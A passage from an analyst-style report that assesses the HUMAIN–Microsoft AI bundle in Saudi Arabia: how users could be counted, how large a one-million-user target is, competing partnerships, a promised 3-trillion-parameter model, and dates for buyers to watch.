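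It's also unclear how long the PC will remain a joint product. According to Hartware's *Qualcomm and HUMAIN Unveil Horizon Ultra AI PC at LEAP 2026* (2026), which reproduces part of the two companies' press release, the next version will introduce HUMAIN's own operating system, HUMAIN OS, in 2027. If HUMAIN OS replaces Windows on those machines, they could count towards HUMAIN's million but do little for Microsoft.

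### What would count as a user

A licensed user is someone an organisation has assigned a licence to. A paying user is one whose licence somebody has paid for, so free trials and licences given away to win a contract don't count. An active user has opened the product within some period, and the total depends heavily on whether that period is a day, a week or a month.

Suppose a ministry takes 10,000 licences for the bundle and gets 2,000 of them free for the first year, so it pays for 8,000. If its staff use the product in 41% of weeks, the average in the field experiment on Copilot, about 4,100 are active in a typical week. Some of those may use only Copilot. If 1,500 of them use HUMAIN ONE, HUMAIN's half of the bundle, a press release could still truthfully report 10,000 licensed users.

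HUMAIN's target would be far easier to reach if it counted people who use only Copilot Chat. Microsoft excludes them from its count of paid Copilot seats, and *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that there are "multiples more" of them.

Growth rates can mislead too. In October, Microsoft said that daily Copilot users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but it gave no new user total (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Without the starting number, nobody outside Microsoft can work out how many people use Copilot daily or what share of paid seats they fill.

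The most informative figure for the bundle would be the number of people, excluding HUMAIN's own staff, who used both products in the past month under a paid licence. Microsoft already uses a comparable measure internally, describing a customer as having "high usage" when more than 80% of the customer's users are active in a month.

### How large a million is

In January 2026 Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or about 3.3%. At that rate, finding a million users would take a base of

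$$1{,}000{,}000\div\frac{15}{450}=30\text{ million subscribers}.$$

That calculation is out of date, because Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats by July. If its subscriber base had grown to about 460 million, Copilot's share was around 6.5%, and at that rate, reaching a million users would require about 15 million subscribers. That share is still a demanding benchmark for the bundle, because its users need HUMAIN ONE as well as Copilot, and the worldwide average includes rich countries where $30 a month is a small part of the cost of employing an office worker.

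The target covers the whole of the Middle East and Africa. The number of office workers in Saudi Arabia would help show how much of it the kingdom could supply. Total employment is a poor substitute because it includes builders, drivers and shop staff, who seldom need such software.

Large contracts give a better sense of scale. Microsoft announced most of the contracts below in July. MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* reports the Volkswagen figure from a later talk by Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business. The last row comes from the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026).

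| Customer | Seats or staff | Stage reported | Contracts of this size in one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | 505,000 | Rolling out | 2.0 |
| EY | 400,000 | Deployed, as part of E7 | 2.5 |
| Volkswagen | 300,000 | Deploying | 3.3 |
| KPMG | 276,000 | Expanding across its workforce | 3.6 |
| HSBC | 200,000 | Committed to buy | 5.0 |
| Abu Dhabi government | 35,000 | Deployed | 28.6 |

The stages in the third column differ. HSBC has committed to seats that its staff may not have yet, while EY has already deployed its seats. A total that includes both measures how many seats customers have contracted for more than how many they use.

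NHS England and EY together come to 905,000, so two customers like them would nearly meet HUMAIN's target. But one is a national health service and the other a worldwide accounting firm, and few employers in the region are as large. Abu Dhabi is a more realistic comparison. Its government added 26,000 licences across 27 public bodies to the 9,000 it already had. It had Copilot storage inside the country, a training programme and a central department to run the project, but it would still need 28 more rollouts of the same size to reach HUMAIN's target.

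HUMAIN set no deadline for reaching a million users, so a buyer has to assume one to judge the pace. If the first customers start in January 2027, reaching a million by the end of 2028 would take about 41,700 new users a month, which is more than Abu Dhabi's entire rollout. With a deadline of the end of 2030, the average falls to about 20,800. The slower pace is possible with strong government backing, but the faster one looks unlikely for a product with no published price.

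Aramco already plans to use HUMAIN's services. If it and companies owned by PIF adopt the bundle, that would be weak evidence that anyone chose it over its rivals, because the buyers' owners also own HUMAIN. A report of 300,000 users should therefore include the share who work for HUMAIN's shareholders and their subsidiaries. These could still be good deployments, and Aramco is a demanding customer.

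### What each company gains

Microsoft wants Saudi ministries and large companies as customers, and a state-owned partner helps it reach them. Whether those customers use ALLAM matters little to Microsoft. Foundry already has more than 11,000 models, so adding another costs little, and Althoff told investors that he expects lasting spending to go to the platform that coordinates models, not to any single model. If a ministry put its agents on Azure because of an Arabic model, Microsoft would benefit even if the ministry later switched to another model.

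Microsoft increasingly earns money from usage as well as licences. Millward reports that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits through usage-based billing grew more than 75% in the quarter to September. Microsoft planned to turn this billing on by default from 1 December for eligible services under its small-business Copilot licence, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user a month. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said the Frontier Company engineers were one way to teach customers when to use usage-based billing.

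HUMAIN gains distribution that would take it years to build. Microsoft has 100,000 Foundry customers and sales staff who already know many of the region's IT departments. HUMAIN also gets a track record to show investors before its planned share listing, and a well-known US partner may reassure those who worry about a young state-owned company.

The partnership matters much more to HUMAIN than to Microsoft. At list price, a million Copilot licences would bring Microsoft $360 million a year, about a tenth of one percent of its $331 billion revenue. For HUMAIN, a million business users would change what kind of company it is. HUMAIN will therefore probably work harder on the bundle than Microsoft and be under more pressure to announce good numbers early. A customer would benefit from having a named contact at Microsoft with the authority to fix a project that goes badly, because the partnership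 is too small to hold the attention of Microsoft's senior management for long.

### HUMAIN's other partners

HUMAIN has spread its bets widely, and several of its partners want the same customers as Microsoft.

- Mistral valued its collaboration with HUMAIN in the hundreds of millions of euros. The two plan frontier models that are strong in Arabic and a joint sales strategy for regulated industries in Saudi Arabia, where the Azure bundle would also need to sell.
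- Under a deal reported in Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*, HUMAIN will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's next models.
- MiniMax built humain-m3, HUMAIN's new Arabic model. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treats the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it also pursues large US partnerships.
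- AWS already has its own version of HUMAIN ONE, and plans an "AI zone" in the kingdom with HUMAIN in the first half of 2027, according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026).

Microsoft has little reason to object to HUMAIN's partnership with Mistral, because it announced in July that it would bring Mistral's models to its own sovereign cloud.

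HUMAIN's model platform, HUMAIN Node, is a more direct rival to Foundry. Middle East AI News describes the strategy behind it as an open marketplace where customers can swap one developer's model for another without rebuilding their systems. Foundry's catalogue offers much the same. HUMAIN has also tended to put new products on its own platforms first. At LEAP, it opened humain-m3 to testers through Node and made HUMAIN Voice, its speech service, immediately available to Saudi developers, while it still only intended to bring ALLAM to Foundry.

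### The stack promised for 15 December

Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, said the 3-trillion-parameter model in the stack due on 15 December would be the largest open-weight model in the world, but he didn't name it.

The best match is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot released the model's weights in July under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which rounds to 3 trillion, and Moonshot also called it the world's largest open-weight model. Amin told Arab News that "we are bringing a state-of-the-art model" and that it would be "available in Saudi", wording that better fits a model HUMAIN would host than one it had trained.

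MiniMax is the main alternative because it already supplies HUMAIN. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that MiniMax was developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for release as early as the third quarter. That model would be slightly smaller than Kimi K3, so it would not be the largest. Neither identification is certain, and HUMAIN could still present something new.

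If the model is Chinese, a bank with US business may have internal rules against using it. If HUMAIN runs the model on its own machines, prompts wouldn't go to China just because a Chinese company trained it. Open weights would give most customers less freedom than they might expect, because nearly everyone would rent the model from HUMAIN or another host. Even at half a byte per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before any room for users' text.

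Amin also promised the model would cut cost and token consumption by 88% compared with models available outside the country. He didn't say which models or what tasks he was comparing. After the launch, a buyer can test this claim cheaply by running the same 400 messages through the model and a model in Foundry.

### Whether "completely independent" is a threat to the bundle

Amin said HUMAIN was one of the few companies that could call itself "completely independent, resilient and sovereign". This may turn out to be fair about who operates the system. He said Saudis had built the software and would run the infrastructure, which would remove some of the risks of a foreign cloud. But his claim is too strong for the supply chain, because HUMAIN's cloud runs on Nvidia and AMD processors with Cisco networking, and the US government controls exports of advanced AI chips. Two months after the planned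 launch of a HUMAIN laptop that runs Windows, Amin also said the company had decided not to buy software from anybody.

The stack and the Azure bundle would compete for Saudi ministries, banks and energy companies. These organisations have the strictest rules on where data may go, and many already use Teams and Outlook, so they could reasonably want either. The overlap is smaller elsewhere. A retailer in Cairo or Nairobi gains little from Saudi control of its AI, and would find it easier to add HUMAIN ONE to its existing office software than to adopt a new platform.

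The stack looks more like a second offer for customers who can't accept Azure than a plan to abandon Microsoft. HUMAIN makes money from either, and it would lose distribution it needs if it dropped the bundle. The greater risk for Azure customers is that their version will fall behind. HUMAIN's engineers have to maintain HUMAIN ONE on their own infrastructure, on AWS and on Azure, and they will probably add new features first to the version that brings HUMAIN the most revenue or prestige.

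To protect itself, a buyer could negotiate a contract that requires HUMAIN to release new agents and ALLAM versions on Azure within, say, 60 days of releasing them on its own platform, and that lets the buyer cancel if it doesn't. HUMAIN's response to that request would also give the buyer some indication of whether it expects to keep the Azure versions current.

### Dates to watch

HUMAIN and its partners set the dates for the stack and the AI zone. The earnings report date follows Microsoft's usual calendar, and the other dates are suggested checkpoints.

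- 15 December 2026: HUMAIN's stack is due. Progress would be a named model with a price and a licence that customers can use that day. If HUMAIN ONE and a new ALLAM launch there with no date for Azure, the bundle has probably slipped down the list.
- Late January 2027: Microsoft reports quarterly results. A new total for paid Copilot seats would update the comparison with HUMAIN's target, and a mention of HUMAIN would be a small sign of commitment.
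- 31 March 2027: By now a newer ALLAM should be in Foundry, and the bundle should have a price and a contract that a customer can sign. If neither exists seven months after the announcements, a buyer should plan without them.
- 30 June 2027: The AI zone from HUMAIN and AWS is due. Check whether HUMAIN ONE has agents there that Azure customers can't get.
- 31 August 2027: A year after the bundle's announcement, at least one customer outside the PIF and Aramco groups should be using it in production and be willing to give a monthly active figure. Another announcement of licences alone would be a poor substitute.
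- 20 September 2027: An even pace towards one million PCs by the end of 2030 would mean about 234,000 sold by this date. New products usually start more slowly, but a total below 50,000, or no total at all, would make the target hard to believe.
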